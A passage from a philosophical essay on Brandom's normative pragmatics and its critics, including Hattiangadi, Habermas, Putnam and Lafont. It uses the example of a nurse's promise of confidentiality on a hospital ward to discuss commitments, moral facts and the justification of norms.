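Brandom credits Kant with the idea that judgments and actions differ from other events because people are responsible for them. In *Analytic Pragmatism, Expressivism, and Modality* (2014), he describes judgments and actions as "a kind of commitment we undertake". For Brandom, to *attribute* a commitment is to take someone else to be committed, and to *acknowledge* one is to take oneself to be committed. A person *undertakes* a commitment when she does something that makes it appropriate for others to attribute it to her, and she can do so without acknowledging it. Brandom's example is the eighteenth-century recruit who accepted a shilling from a recruiting officer. He enlisted by taking the coin, even if he was drunk and thought somebody was buying him another drink.

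People normally treat a speaker as entitled to a claim until someone has a reason to challenge it, and then she has to defend it. Others may repeat the claim on her authority and refer any challenge back to her. Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one prevents a person from being entitled to the other. A person can still be committed to both, as people often are when they make two promises and can keep only one.

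Brandom compares this practice to keeping score in baseball. Each participant in a conversation keeps track of what everyone, including herself, is committed and entitled to, and each new utterance changes the score. Baseball has an official scorer, but in conversation everyone keeps a separate score, based partly on her own beliefs, and the scores can differ.

Suppose the nurse is talking to the ward sister and a porter. A Dr Lind has asked for the patient's record. The sister says that Dr Lind left the case on Monday, but the nurse thinks she has confused the patient with the man in the next bed. The porter believes the sister. The table shows how each of them keeps score as the conversation goes on.

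| What is said | The nurse's score | The sister's score | The porter's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse says she has promised to show the record only to people who are treating the patient. | She is bound to refuse everyone else. Her colleagues have no new commitments. | The nurse is bound to refuse everyone else. | The nurse is bound to refuse everyone else. |
| The sister says that Dr Lind stopped treating him on Monday. | The sister is committed to this claim but not entitled to it. The nurse may still show Dr Lind the record. | The nurse is bound to refuse Dr Lind. | The sister is committed to her claim and entitled to it. The nurse is bound to refuse Dr Lind. |
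| The nurse says she will show Dr Lind the record at four. | She is committed to showing it, which her promise allows. | The nurse is committed to showing it and also to refusing. She is not entitled to show it. | The nurse is committed to showing it and also to refusing. She is not entitled to show it. |
| The porter reads from the whiteboard that the consultant put Dr Lind back on the case that morning. | The porter is entitled to his claim. The nurse may show the record, as she thought. | The porter is entitled to his claim. The nurse may show the record after all. | The nurse may show the record after all. |

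The sister can work out what the nurse owes from the promise and her own beliefs about Dr Lind, without consulting a rule. When those beliefs change, so does her score. She might state her inference by saying "If he isn't treating the patient, she has to refuse him", and somebody could then dispute it. Brandom thinks words like "if" and "not" let people state relations between claims that they could already respect in practice.

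He treats "ought" similarly. One example in *Articulating Reasons* (2000) is a person who decides not to pass on some gossip because doing so would hurt somebody and achieve nothing. Another is "I am a bank employee going to work, so I shall wear a necktie." A scorekeeper who endorses the necktie inference takes it to hold for anyone who works at the bank, while one who endorses the gossip inference takes it to hold for anyone at all. Saying that the bank employee ought to wear a tie, or that nobody ought to spread harmful gossip, makes these endorsements explicit. The theory therefore allows for moral commitments that do not come from a promise or a job, such as that of the visitor who sees the record on an unattended screen. But the theory relies partly on scorekeepers' endorsements, and scorekeepers can endorse bad inferences.

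### How a speaker can be wrong about her own commitments

When the nurse announced that she would show Dr Lind the record, the sister kept two lists for her. One contained the commitments the nurse acknowledged, and the other contained those the sister thought the nurse really had, given her promise and the facts about Dr Lind. Brandom uses the difference between the lists to explain how people can be wrong about their own commitments. A promise binds a person to whatever follows from it together with the facts, including facts she doesn't know, so a nurse can break her promise while believing that she is keeping it.

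We can report both lists in ordinary language. If the sister says that the nurse means to show the record to "the doctor treating him", she describes the plan in words that the nurse would accept. If she says that the nurse means to show it to a man who has left the case, she describes the same plan using what she herself takes to be true. Philosophers call the first report *de dicto* and the second *de re*. Brandom thinks that people who can move between them already distinguish what someone takes to be correct from what is correct, and that no one needs a view from outside all the scorekeepers to do so.

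A speaker therefore has authority over only part of what she does when she promises. According to *Criticism and normativity* (Testa, 2009), Brandom takes this idea from Hegel. An individual decides whether to bind herself to a norm, but she does not determine its content alone, because she needs other people to hold her to it. The nurse was free not to promise, but once she has promised, she cannot make a journalist count as treating the patient by deciding to use "treating" that way.

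The sister's second list records only her own view, however, and she can be wrong too. She and the porter agreed that the nurse was bound to refuse Dr Lind, but both were wrong, because he was already back on the case. Brandom insists that agreement does not settle what is correct. He opposes accounts on which the community as a whole decides this, and describes the social side of language as a relation between individuals who keep score on one another. Every scorekeeper distinguishes between what people take to be correct and what is correct, and she can apply this distinction to any opinion, including one that everyone shares or one she used to hold.

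The last chapter of *Articulating Reasons* supports this with an argument about content. Consider the claims "The nurse is bound to refuse Dr Lind" and "Everyone on the ward takes the nurse to be bound to refuse Dr Lind". If the consultant has put Dr Lind back on the case, that rules out only the first claim, while a cleaner who thinks the nurse isn't bound is a counterexample only to the second. Inferentialists hold that claims incompatible with different things differ in meaning, so saying that the nurse is bound is not just reporting what the ward thinks.

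This is a good argument against the crude view that being bound *means* being taken by everyone to be bound. But it does not show what makes it true that the nurse is bound. Two claims can differ in meaning even though the same facts make them true, as "This is water" and "This is H₂O" perhaps do. Brandom does hold that there would be no commitments if people did not take one another to have them.

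### Are the attitudes only dispositions to punish?

The theory explains commitments by normative attitudes, which raises the question of what those attitudes consist in. Brandom wants them to be possible for creatures without a language, because he uses them to explain how language has meaning. He adapts John Haugeland's thought experiment about early hominids who cannot yet talk or think in concepts but already use sanctions to treat one another's behaviour as correct or incorrect. In Brandom's simplest example, a member of the group may enter a certain hut only if he displays a leaf from a particular tree, and the others beat anyone who enters without one.

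In a passage that Hattiangadi quotes, Brandom writes that one can at first explain the attitude of attributing a commitment as a "disposition or willingness to impose sanctions". If the attitude is only that, he has still reduced commitments to dispositions, namely those of other people. If it also includes something normative, he has explained one normative thing in terms of another.

Brandom chooses the second option. He says that his account is "norms all the way down" and that he does not try to replace normative vocabulary with naturalistic vocabulary. In another version of the example, a person who enters the hut without a leaf is not beaten but loses the right to attend a weekly festival. This punishment changes what he is entitled to do, so describing it requires mentioning a further norm. Even a beating is a sanction only if the others treat it as an appropriate response to a violation,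 which they would not do if someone hit him by accident. Sanctions can also be incorrect, as when the group punishes a man who did have a leaf in his hand.

It therefore matters which attitudes create commitments. If any attitude can create one, the hominids who beat the man with the leaf make it true that he broke the rule. If only correct attitudes can, something must make them correct besides someone taking them to be correct. Brandom favours the second view, so he can say that a group's sanctions may be misplaced, but he gives up on explaining correctness completely in terms of how people react.

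Rosen (1997), in *Who makes the rules around here?*, attacked Brandom's order of explanation. According to Hattiangadi, Rosen could not make sense of the claim that taking something to be correct comes before its being correct and makes it so. He allowed that something like this is true of money. A piece of paper is money because people believe, among other things, that others will accept it in payment. But those beliefs already have contents, and Brandom is trying to explain how anything gets a content in the first place. Brandom cannot say that the hominids believe the man should have carried a leaf, since they have no beliefs yet.

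Hattiangadi bases her own objection on an example. John points at something and makes the sounds "that's red", and Emma becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances but not others. Later she does punish him. It is unclear whether she had attributed to him a commitment to say "that's not blue" or "that's not grue". "Grue" is an invented word that applies to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Emma cannot have had either commitment in mind, because she cannot yet think. Her dispositions cannot settle the question either, since Brandom himself argued that no set of reactions, or dispositions to react, picks out a unique regularity. Adding that Emma must attribute commitments *correctly* would require an explanation of how she grasps the standard of correctness, and the regress of rules would begin again. Hattiangadi concludes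 that the theory is at best "a sophisticated dispositionalism", which is inadequate by Brandom's own criteria.

Hattiangadi anticipates two replies. The first is that we supply the norms when we describe the hominids as treating each other's behaviour as correct, just as anthropologists can hardly avoid relying on their own standards when they interpret strangers. But the hominids are meant to show how norms could exist before anyone could state them. If they have norms only because we describe them in normative language, implicit norms depend on explicit ones, which reverses the intended explanation. The second reply is that Brandom takes norms for granted and builds a theory of meaning on them. She admits that this fits most of the book, but it does not fit his announcement that he will meet the conditions Wittgenstein's arguments impose.

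Salis defends Brandom with a distinction from Joseph Heath. External sanctions, such as beatings, condition behaviour, while internal sanctions, such as exclusion from the festival, change someone's status within the practice. Salis argues that Hattiangadi assumes all sanctions must ultimately be external, and that Brandom need not agree. In his view, the participants' expectations of each other are part of what makes a blow a sanction, so it makes no sense to ask from outside the practice what Emma punished John for, and those who belong to the practice already know.

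This is convincing about the nurse and her colleagues but much less so about Emma and John. When the sister stops talking as the nurse comes into the staff room, the nurse may well know what she has done, because she and the sister both have the concept of a confidential record. Emma and John have no such concepts, so saying that they already know why she hit him credits them with what the theory was supposed to explain. Salis himself calls the position a "bedrock primitivism" about implicit norms. He also mentions Heath's observation that everyday sanctions often look external, as when a parent won't pass the food until a child asks nicely.

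Salis also argues that reductive accounts rely on notions such as causation, disposition and necessity, which have no uncontroversial account in non-modal terms either, so a philosopher who takes "would" for granted cannot fairly object to one who takes "ought" for granted. This argument has some force, especially because dispositionalists have had so much trouble with glasses in packing material. Still, science uses causal notions all the time and does not obviously need normative ones, so the reductionist can claim to have started with something that everybody needs. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, offers a reading of Brandom's book that is neither reductive nor circular, but concedes that this reading requires correcting Brandom's own account of what he is doing.

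Rosen and Hattiangadi object to a theory of all meaning. A theory of promises can be less ambitious, because the people on the ward can already think and talk. The patient believes that the nurse told him she would keep silent, the nurse knows that he believes it, and both understand what silence would involve. A promise may then be quite like money, where even Rosen accepts that people's attitudes can create a status. So Brandom could be wrong about how language began but right that the nurse is bound because people in a certain practice treat words like hers as binding. That would still not reduce her commitment to dispositions, because these attitudes include taking her to be *bound*, and the account does not define being bound in other terms.

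### Peregrin's natural history of norms

The Czech philosopher Jaroslav Peregrin wants to keep inferentialism without leaving norms themselves unexplained. He led the research project *Inferentialism naturalized* (2020–2024), on how norms, meanings and reasons fit into the natural world, and his book *Normative Species* is subtitled *How Naturalized Inferentialism Explains Us*. In *Human Normative World* (2021), he argues that appealing to rationality, language or submission to moral rules explains little about how humans differ from other animals, because these notions need explaining themselves. He looks instead to the world of norms that people have created and live in.

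In *On the Very Idea of a Normative Attitude*, Sultanescu (2025) describes Peregrin's *Normative Species* as an account of how normativity emerged. She agrees with Peregrin that meaning depends on the way many people's thinking intersects, but doubts parts of his account of that intersection.

We can explain how something emerged without explaining what it consists in. In one plausible history, our ancestors first copied one another, then resisted individuals who behaved oddly, and later resisted those who picked on someone for no reason. Each step would involve only behaviour that biologists already study, and the history might explain why there are creatures who make promises. It would not follow that the nurse's being bound consists in such behaviour, just as we can't learn what it is to be somebody's husband from the history of marriage.

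A naturalist who wanted the stronger conclusion would face the gerrymandering objection again, because all the resistance our ancestors ever showed fits many different norms. Millikan's appeal to what explains survival might select the wrong one, since a practice can survive by benefiting some of its members by harming others. But someone who wants only to show that promising is not supernatural may not need the stronger conclusion. Brandom himself says that his hominids' abilities are neither magical nor mysterious, and that they consist of reliable dispositions to respond to different things in different ways. He and a naturalist could agree about everything the hominids do and disagree only about whether a non-normative description of it leaves out what they are obliged to do.

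### Whether a whole community can be wrong

If commitments depend on attitudes, it may seem that the nurses on the ward that conceals medication errors cannot be wrong when they think they are bound to conceal them. Lewis (2018) raises two similar worries in *Hegel and the Ethics of Brandom's Metaphysics*. He accuses Brandom of "social positivism", under which nobody inside or outside a practice can criticise it, and he thinks Brandom cannot explain the difference between legitimate and illegitimate norms.

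The first complaint seems too strong. All the nurses can be wrong about what they are committed to, just as the sister and the porter were wrong about Dr Lind. Suppose every nurse has also promised to tell her patients anything that affects their treatment. An overdose affects a patient's treatment, so each nurse is committed to telling her patient about one, even if none of them has drawn that inference and they would all be angry with a colleague who did.

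Participants can also criticise the inferences on which a practice relies. Brandom borrows an example from the British philosopher Michael Dummett, the insult "Boche". People applied the word to all Germans and inferred from it that they were more cruel than other Europeans. Someone who rejects the inference from being German to being cruel cannot use the word, even to deny that a particular German is a Boche. She has to say what is wrong with the word instead. On the ward, the staff may call anyone who reports an error "disloyal" and conclude that she can't be trusted. If one of them puts this reasoning into words, another can ask why reporting an error should make a nurse less trustworthy to a patient.

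Brandom extends this reply over time by a comparison with case law. Lewis explains that a judge who applies a legal concept to a new case is answerable to earlier decisions, but also helps to determine what the concept means. Later judges decide whether she got it right, and are judged in turn. If hospitals once counted only written notes as part of a patient's record, a later decision might include photographs and explain why confidentiality covered them all along. A community can therefore be wrong at a given time, judged by what its successors have good reason to say.

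But a judge can also construct a tidy line of precedents for a bad law. Lawyers in a society with slavery could refine the concept of property, decide difficult cases by analogy with earlier ones, and present each decision as a better understanding of what owners had always been entitled to. The case-law model explains how someone can be mistaken about a norm she has inherited, but it is less useful for judging whether she should have accepted that norm.

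Brandom can best answer Lewis's second complaint with the Hegelian idea of reciprocal recognition. On his reading of Hegel, people can bind themselves only in a community whose members hold each other responsible and have authority over each other. The concealing ward lacks this reciprocity. The staff exercise authority over patients, who have to trust them with their bodies, but a patient who does not know about the overdose cannot hold anyone responsible for it. The practice works only as long as the staff prevent some of the people concerned from keeping score. An advocate of Brandom's theory could therefore say that the nurses' agreement among themselves is not the kind of recognition that creates a genuine commitment.

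Lewis replies that Brandom assumes this reciprocity as an ideal condition of keeping score at all, whereas Hegel sees it as an ethical achievement that real communities often lack. Lewis thinks that to tell legitimate norms from illegitimate ones, we have to ask whether the people who respond to a norm do so as free and equal members of the community. That seems right about the ward, but it adds a moral standard that we cannot simply read off the score. The nurses on the ward keep score and understand one another well. If one of them asks why patients should have equal standing, her colleagues can tell her who on the ward treats them as having it, but she is asking for a reason to treat them that way.

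## Habermas's objection that facts and norms are justified differently

A nurse on the ward where staff conceal medication errors may know what her colleagues expect of her and still wonder whether she should comply. Jürgen Habermas thought that only reasons everyone concerned could accept, including patients, could settle that question. He also thought that such reasons do more to establish that a norm is right than that a factual claim is true, and he accused Brandom of losing this difference. He makes the accusation at the end of "From Kant to Hegel", his essay on *Making It Explicit*, published in the *European Journal of Philosophy* in 2000 alongside Brandom's reply. Brandom quotes the sentences he is answering, so readers can follow the exchange from the reply alone.

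### Truth and rightness

Suppose a drug chart states that a patient received ten milligrams of morphine at noon. Two nurses signed it, and the count of ampoules in the cupboard agrees. Everyone is justified in believing the chart, but the factory may have mislabelled an ampoule that contained no morphine, and the chart would then be false even if everyone on the ward agreed with it. When we say that a claim may be false however well justified it is, we are making what Habermas, in *Communicative Ethics*, calls the "cautionary" use of the word "true".

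He explained the gap there as the difference between justification in our context and justification in every context. Someone who asserts a claim accepts an obligation to defend it against all future objections. In *Truth and Justification*, he tied truth more closely to the world. The book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as wanting a concept of truth that "connects the result of successful justification with something in the objective world". The contents of the ampoule would be an example. He held that moral judgments have no such "justification-independent point of reference".

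Habermas therefore speaks of the rightness of moral norms instead of their truth. A norm is right if it deserves recognition, which it does if everyone affected could accept it in a discussion under ideal conditions. Ideal agreement about the morphine would only be a sign that the chart is correct, whereas ideal agreement that patients should be told about errors would help make that norm valid.

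He connects this with a distinction between the objective world, which an observer can describe from outside, and the social world, which consists of legitimately ordered relations between people. Habermas thinks that only participants have access to the social world. It also has a history, because its members' beliefs, practices and languages are part of it. In the essay "Rightness versus Truth", he added that moral convictions fail differently from factual ones. If the ampoule held only salt water, the patient will still be in pain at one o'clock, whatever is written on the chart. A moral conviction fails when other people object to it and those who hold it cannot answer them.

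A whole ward can still be wrong on this view, for example if its members agreed without asking the patients or because they were afraid of the consultant. But Habermas holds that a norm cannot be wrong if everyone affected would accept it under ideal conditions.

### The two principles

Habermas states the view in two principles, which he labels (D), for discourse, and (U), for universalization. In substance they are:

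*(D) A norm can claim to be valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in a practical discourse.*

*(U) A norm is valid if all concerned could jointly and freely accept the effects that its general observance would foreseeably have on each person's interests and values.*

A practical discourse is a discussion in which people try to convince one another, by giving reasons, that a norm deserves to be followed. No one who could contribute may be excluded, and everyone has an equal chance to speak. Participants must mean what they say, and only the better argument may sway them. Habermas distinguishes the agreement they reach from a contract that each person signs for his own advantage. If every patient accepted the hospital's offer of free parking in return for never asking about errors, that would be a bargain and would not show that the norm was right.

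The norm of concealment clearly fails (U). If hospitals generally followed it, their staff would avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, but a patient who had received an overdose might not get the treatment he needed. He could not freely accept that, and neither could a nurse who imagined herself in his place. This gives the doubting nurse a reason to think that concealment is wrong, which a record of who holds whom responsible on the ward does not give her.

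Kant had also proposed a test for norms, but a person could carry it out alone by asking whether she could will her principle as a law for everyone. Habermas wanted real discussion, because people understand their own lives differently and nobody can reliably imagine how a norm looks to everybody else. But no real discussion could include everyone affected by a hospital's rules, since some are unconscious and others are not yet born, so he has to let participants speak for those absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* concludes that this makes his test hard to distinguish from one a person could carry out alone.

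Habermas hoped to derive (U) from what people take for granted whenever they argue. Someone who tries to convince others by reasons alone already presupposes that those others may speak and that nobody is forcing them to agree. He thought (U) would follow from these presuppositions together with an idea of what it is to justify a norm. He denied that this derivation was circular. On his account, the duty to hear an opponent out is part of arguing, not a moral duty to treat him well afterward.

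Almost nobody thinks the derivation works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas gradually gave up the claim that the derivation was a matter of logic, and presented (U) as an inference to the best explanation, supported by a theory of how modern societies developed. Seyla Benhabib argued that (U) was redundant and that (D) needed openly moral premises of universal respect and equal reciprocity. If she is right, Habermas's answer to the nurse who asks why patients should have equal standing already assumes that they should. The answer may still be correct, but it would not persuade a colleague who rejected that assumption.

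### The charge against Brandom

Brandom counts it as a fact that the nurse is bound to silence. Facts are normally things we find out, and our responsibility is to get them right. Habermas feared that if norms are facts, the nurse's responsibility for what she does would be reduced to a responsibility for finding out how things already are. In a sentence Brandom quotes, Habermas insists that agents' responsibility for their conduct "is not exhausted by their epistemic responsibility for what they may assert".

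Habermas's distinction between facts and norms does seem worth protecting. One nurse misreads the staff list and shows a patient's record to a doctor who has left the case. Another reads the list correctly but shows him the record anyway, because he is charming. Only the first nurse was mistaken about the facts, so a theory that treated the second nurse's failing as another factual mistake would misdescribe it.

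Habermas used one of Brandom's examples of practical reasoning, the rule that bank employees should wear neckties. He argued that justifying the rule depends less on factual arguments than on "strong evaluations", or convictions about what is worthwhile. Members of a bourgeois culture connect a certain way of dressing with being trustworthy with money. A sociologist could report that connection as a fact about them. But an employee who asks why he should wear a tie wants to know whether the connection is a good reason to wear one, and he could accept the sociologist's report without learning that.

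Habermas also complained that Brandom's scorekeepers resemble an audience. They assess what a speaker says, whereas someone who is addressed is expected to answer. Everyone on the ward can keep score of the nurse's promise, but she made it to the patient, who could have declined it and can still release her from it. Brandom largely accepts this description. He replies that participants can challenge one another, and that language as a whole has no purpose, so mutual understanding cannot be its purpose. He compares people in conversation to ballroom dancers, who share a dance by making different movements. The comparison fits much of what happens between colleagues, but it does not explain why the patient can release the nurse and the porter cannot. Brandom's theory could accommodate this by giving the patient special authority over the promise, though he does not discuss the case in his reply.

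### Brandom's reply

Brandom agrees that we should keep the difference between what we find and what we make, and he claims to preserve it as a difference between two kinds of fact. If the universe has enough mass to collapse eventually under its own gravity, that is a non-normative fact. It is a normative fact that the nurse is bound. Stating this fact takes words like "commitment", and the fact depends on people treating one another as committed.

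People can therefore create normative facts as well as discover them. In a note to the reply, Brandom mentions making a promise as one way to do this. When the nurse gave her word, she created a duty to keep it that had not existed before.

Brandom denies that there were norms before there were people, although he thinks he can see why his theory worried Habermas. On that theory, the world consisted of facts long before there were people, facts have a conceptual structure, and using concepts is subject to norms, so it might seem that norms also came before people. Brandom replies that a million years before anyone spoke, it was already true that a lump of ice melted if it became warm enough. But it is correct to infer "The ice is melting" from "The ice is warm enough" only because of what these sentences mean, and they came to mean it much later. He adds that the order in which we have to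 understand things may differ from the order in which they came to exist. Physicists might be unable to understand a certain particle without the idea of a detector for it, and then use the detector to discover that the particles had existed all along. Similarly, we may be unable to understand what a fact is without understanding what it is to make a claim, although there were facts before anyone claimed anything.

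Habermas had also objected that if norms govern beliefs as well as intentions, nothing separates describing from prescribing. Brandom answers that the two kinds of commitment have different roles in practical reasoning. A commitment to do something can be a premise or a conclusion, while a belief can only be a premise. The nurse can combine her promise with her belief that the doctor has left the case and conclude that she will refuse him. She can then reason from that intention to locking the screen before he arrives. But it would be absurd for her to infer from wanting to refuse him that he has left the case. The distinction also separates the two nurses who showed the record, since one had a false belief and the other had true beliefs but acted against a commitment she acknowledged.

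Against Habermas's claim that "facts play no essential role in the justification of norms", Brandom offers a short argument:

*I am committed to bringing it about that q.*
*It is a fact that p is a necessary condition of q.*
*So I am committed to bringing it about that p, whether I realise it or not.*

His example is that saving the rain forests might require many workers to lose their jobs (he seems to have swapped the letters). On the ward, the nurse is committed to keeping the patient's diagnosis from his visitors. If the printer in the corridor is about to print a copy, she is committed to stopping it, even if she doesn't know the printer is on. Sometimes she has no right to take the necessary step, such as locking a fire door. She is then committed to something she is not entitled to do, and has to reconsider what she undertook.

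Habermas distinguishes discourses of justification from discourses of application, so he could answer that this concerns how to apply a norm, not how to justify it. But (U) makes a norm's validity depend on the foreseeable effects of observing it. Nobody could tell whether a rule about medication errors satisfies (U) without knowing what happens to patients who are never told about the errors. By his own principle, then, facts are essential to justifying norms. He can still maintain that they are not enough, which Brandom concedes about non-normative facts.

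Treating both kinds of claim as factual makes it easy to explain reasoning that mixes them. The nurse combines a claim about the doctor, which is true or false, with a norm about promises, which is right or wrong. If truth and rightness are separate, one has to ask which of them the argument passes on to its conclusion. *What is a Validity Claim?* points out that Habermas never precisely defined validity, the general notion that covers both. It argues that for rightness to be analogous to truth, it must be what good arguments preserve in its own system of logic, and it must also explain the meaning of a class of utterances, as truth does for assertions. According to the paper, these two demands are in tension. Habermas can say that mixed arguments preserve validity in general, but then his explanation depends mostly on the notion he left undefined.

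Brandom's reply about the neckties is less satisfying. He says that Habermas's "strong evaluations" are commitments, which the employee took on by accepting the job or which the customers have, and that their existence is a normative fact. This explains how the employee came to be bound, but not whether a bank should have such a rule. Brandom's theory lets people raise that question, because anyone may challenge an entitlement and ask for reasons, but it contains no general account of which reasons would be good enough.

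Brandom does not treat norms as existing before us, so Habermas's charge that he levels the distinction between facts and norms fails in that form. But Habermas has a criterion for deciding which of our norms deserve to be followed, and Brandom has none. This seems to be their real disagreement. If the nurses on the concealing ward have promised their patients honesty and their colleagues silence, Brandom can say that these commitments are incompatible and that the nurses are not entitled to both, but only Habermas has a criterion for saying which should give way.

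### Two routes to morality

Brandom describes *Making It Explicit* as "officially silent" on morality. He deliberately left the words "morality" and "ethics" out of the book because he thought philosophers had concentrated so much on moral norms that they misunderstood the norms involved in using any concept. To show that his theory leaves room for morality, he sketches two very different ways of continuing it but endorses neither.

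The first is scepticism about whether moral reasons form a distinct kind. The nurse has several reasons to keep silent. She gave her word, the patient would be hurt, she could lose her job, and gossiping about the sick is contemptible. A sceptic accepts these as reasons, and need not reduce them all to self-interest, but doubts that any principle separates the moral ones from the rest. Criteria such as being universal or outweighing all other reasons seem to include some non-moral reasons and exclude some moral ones. The idea of a special moral obligation might even be a relic of belief in divine commands.

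The second route follows Kant and Habermas. If giving and asking for reasons commits people to treating one another in certain ways, they have those commitments whether or not they are disposed to acknowledge them. *Towards Reconciling Two Heroes* (Brandom, 2015) describes commitments of this kind as unconditional for anyone who judges and acts. A person could escape them only by giving up reasoning altogether, and Brandom thinks nobody could have a reason to do that.

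This would bring Brandom very close to Habermas, but he would also inherit the problem of getting from the rules of argument to morality. The staff who conceal errors argue with one another, and may do so fairly. To show that this commits them to being honest with patients, Brandom would have to show that they cannot consistently limit the exchange of reasons to colleagues. They do ask patients where it hurts and rely on the answers, so they already treat patients as people who can make claims. It is much less clear that this commits the staff to answering patients' own questions truthfully. Habermas says that no moral obligation follows from the presuppositions of argument alone.

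### A case for levelling

Brandom insisted in his defence that he keeps facts and norms apart. Steinberger (2022), in *Habermas, Brandom and the Politics of Pragmatism*, calls this defence "both unconvincing and unnecessary". He finds it unconvincing because factual beliefs also have the features that Brandom uses to distinguish norms. People who reject well-established science are refusing a commitment, and nobody today is entitled to believe that the Sun goes round the Earth. Steinberger thinks that if all facts are conceptual, as Brandom holds, then all facts, not only normative ones, seem to be products of social institutions.

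He finds the defence unnecessary because he thinks factual and normative claims are justified in the same way. In either case, a claim is true if people cannot deny it without contradicting other beliefs in the system they share. His model is Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates refutes one definition of piety after another by showing that each conflicts with something Euthyphro will not give up. On this reading, treating facts and norms alike is an advantage of Brandom's theory, since it makes moral and political claims as capable of truth as any others.

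The first argument leaves out Brandom's distinction between claiming something and what one claims. Ice melts whether or not anybody believes it does. But whether the nurse is bound depends on people, as does the belief that she is. Brandom can therefore hold that believing is a social practice without holding that all facts are social products.

The second argument makes it too easy to justify a bad norm. Staff who conceal errors may believe that patients worry needlessly, that lawsuits ruin good hospitals and that the sick are better off not knowing. These beliefs support one another. A critic might object that they contradict every nurse's wish to be told about an overdose if she were the patient. But a nurse who sincerely preferred not to know would have coherent beliefs, and it is hard to see why her preference should settle what patients may learn. When rival systems of belief have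 too little in common, Steinberger sees only avoidance or war as options. Habermas requires that those affected could agree to a norm, which gives patients a say even if the staff's beliefs are consistent.

### Putnam on values and norms

Habermas also separates moral norms from values. Moral norms bind everyone and concern what is equally in everyone's interest, while values concern what a person or community finds worth striving for. On his view, the staff of a ward can reason about the kind of care they admire, but their conclusion holds only for people who share their outlook and can never outweigh a moral norm.

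The American philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked this separation in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). He argued that we often cannot state or apply norms without value words such as "cruel" or "kind". Philosophers call such concepts thick because they describe and evaluate at once. A norm against cruelty to patients can be no more objective than judgments about what is cruel. If those judgments only expressed a community's outlook, the norm would not hold for everyone either. Ramirez Calle's German dissertation (2004) examines how far this criticism applies to Habermas and likewise connects it to the question of how to understand thick concepts.

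Putnam doubted that ideal discussion could solve the problem. He imagined a father who torments his son by teasing him and dismisses the boy's tears by saying that he has to learn to take it. The father may be sincere, let everybody speak and threaten no one, and still fail to see that he is being cruel. If we require participants in an ideal discussion to recognise cruelty, we need the concept of cruelty to define an ideal discussion, so agreement in such a discussion cannot be what makes judgments about cruelty valid.

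Habermas replied that people can be right or wrong about values, but only by the standards of a shared way of life, whereas moral norms claim universal validity. He admitted a "remnant of the good at the core of the right", which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded as a feature of his theory and not a threat to it. He can also point out that the child, or someone speaking for him, must also agree, so the father's obtuseness would not decide the matter. This works as long as somebody can put the harm into words. If the night staff mock a confused patient, he may only become withdrawn, and whoever speaks for him will need to see what they are doing to him before the discussion starts.

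### Whether rightness depends on facts about interests

Cristina Lafont raised a different objection in *Moral Objectivity and Reasonable Agreement* (2004). People who argue about whether a norm is right assume that there is something to get right. In factual disputes, the objective world plays this role. She argued that in moral disputes, theories like Habermas's have to assume that people share fundamental interests, and that a norm either serves these interests or does not. If so, everyone could agree on a norm and be mistaken about it. Agreement would then be evidence of rightness, much as the signatures on the drug chart are evidence that the patient received morphine. Lafont proposed distinguishing more sharply between just norms and legitimate ones, which leaves agreement an important role in making norms legitimate.

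Habermas's own distinction between agreement and bargaining supports her. If participants agree for reasons, those reasons must concern something other than the agreement itself. A patient objects to concealment because an untreated overdose could kill him, and he has that reason before he learns what anyone else thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related point by Christopher McMahon about (U). If the judgment must be joint, each participant must suspend his own judgment until all the others have given theirs, so nobody has a reason to judge either way.

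Habermas would answer that interests are not fixed before the discussion begins. He requires participants to be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others, so nobody can list human interests in advance and check norms against the list. A patient who says he would rather not hear about errors may change his mind when he meets a woman whose kidneys failed because no one told her about one. But it is natural to say that he was mistaken before and has learned something about what matters to him. Habermas leaves some room for this, since he writes that moral insight involves discovery as well as construction.

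Lafont's amendment requires facts about what harms and benefits people, which doctors and patients can investigate together, but not the moral facts independent of human beings that some moral realists believe in. Facts about harms and benefits would not by themselves establish that a norm is right only if it serves everyone's interests equally, so a norm would still need a kind of justification that the drug chart does not. But that justification would have to fit the facts about people's interests, and everyone involved could be wrong about those facts. The amendment therefore gives facts a larger role in moral justification than Habermas allowed in his criticism of Brandom.

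## Moral realism: the view that there are moral facts

Cristina Lafont wanted moral norms to be judged by facts about what harms and benefits people. Moral realists go further and hold that some moral claims are themselves true, regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Brandom also believes in normative facts, but he thinks they depend on people taking one another to be committed. Suikkanen's *Non-Naturalism* uses Russ Shafer-Landau's strict definition of realism, under which the truth of a moral claim does not depend on any actual or ideal person's attitude towards it.

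A realist can admit that the nurse had no duty of silence before she gave her word. Suppose a dispositionalist solved the problem of error and showed that having a commitment consists in how a person and those around her tend to behave. The realist could accept this and agree that the nurses on the concealing ward are committed to hiding medication errors, but add that it is wrong of them to hide the errors. The realist denies that anyone's tendency to keep or enforce a commitment makes the commitment right.

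Realists disagree about what sort of facts moral facts are. Naturalists think they are natural facts, like facts about weight and temperature, which people discover by observation or which help to explain events. Non-naturalists think they are a separate kind of fact. Suikkanen illustrates the difference by imagining that God has created every object in the world with all its natural properties. According to non-naturalists, nothing is right or wrong until God also adds moral properties and laws that connect them to the natural ones.

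Naturalists have proposed many candidates for the property of being valuable. *Realism Moral* (2014) lists being pleasant, being preferred, being what someone would still prefer if she had full information, and being what an impartial spectator would approve of. The last two are dispositional because they concern how people would respond.

### Lewis on what we would want to want

David Lewis put forward the best-known theory of this kind in 1989, and later reprinted it as *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999). Its central claim is:

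*X is a value if and only if, under ideal conditions, we would be disposed to value X.*

For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. The ideal conditions are full imaginative acquaintance, in which a person imagines as vividly and completely as possible what it would be like for the thing to be realised. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) explains that the scope of "we" depends on how widely people share the relevant dispositions. In the limiting case, a speaker who calls something valuable speaks only for himself.

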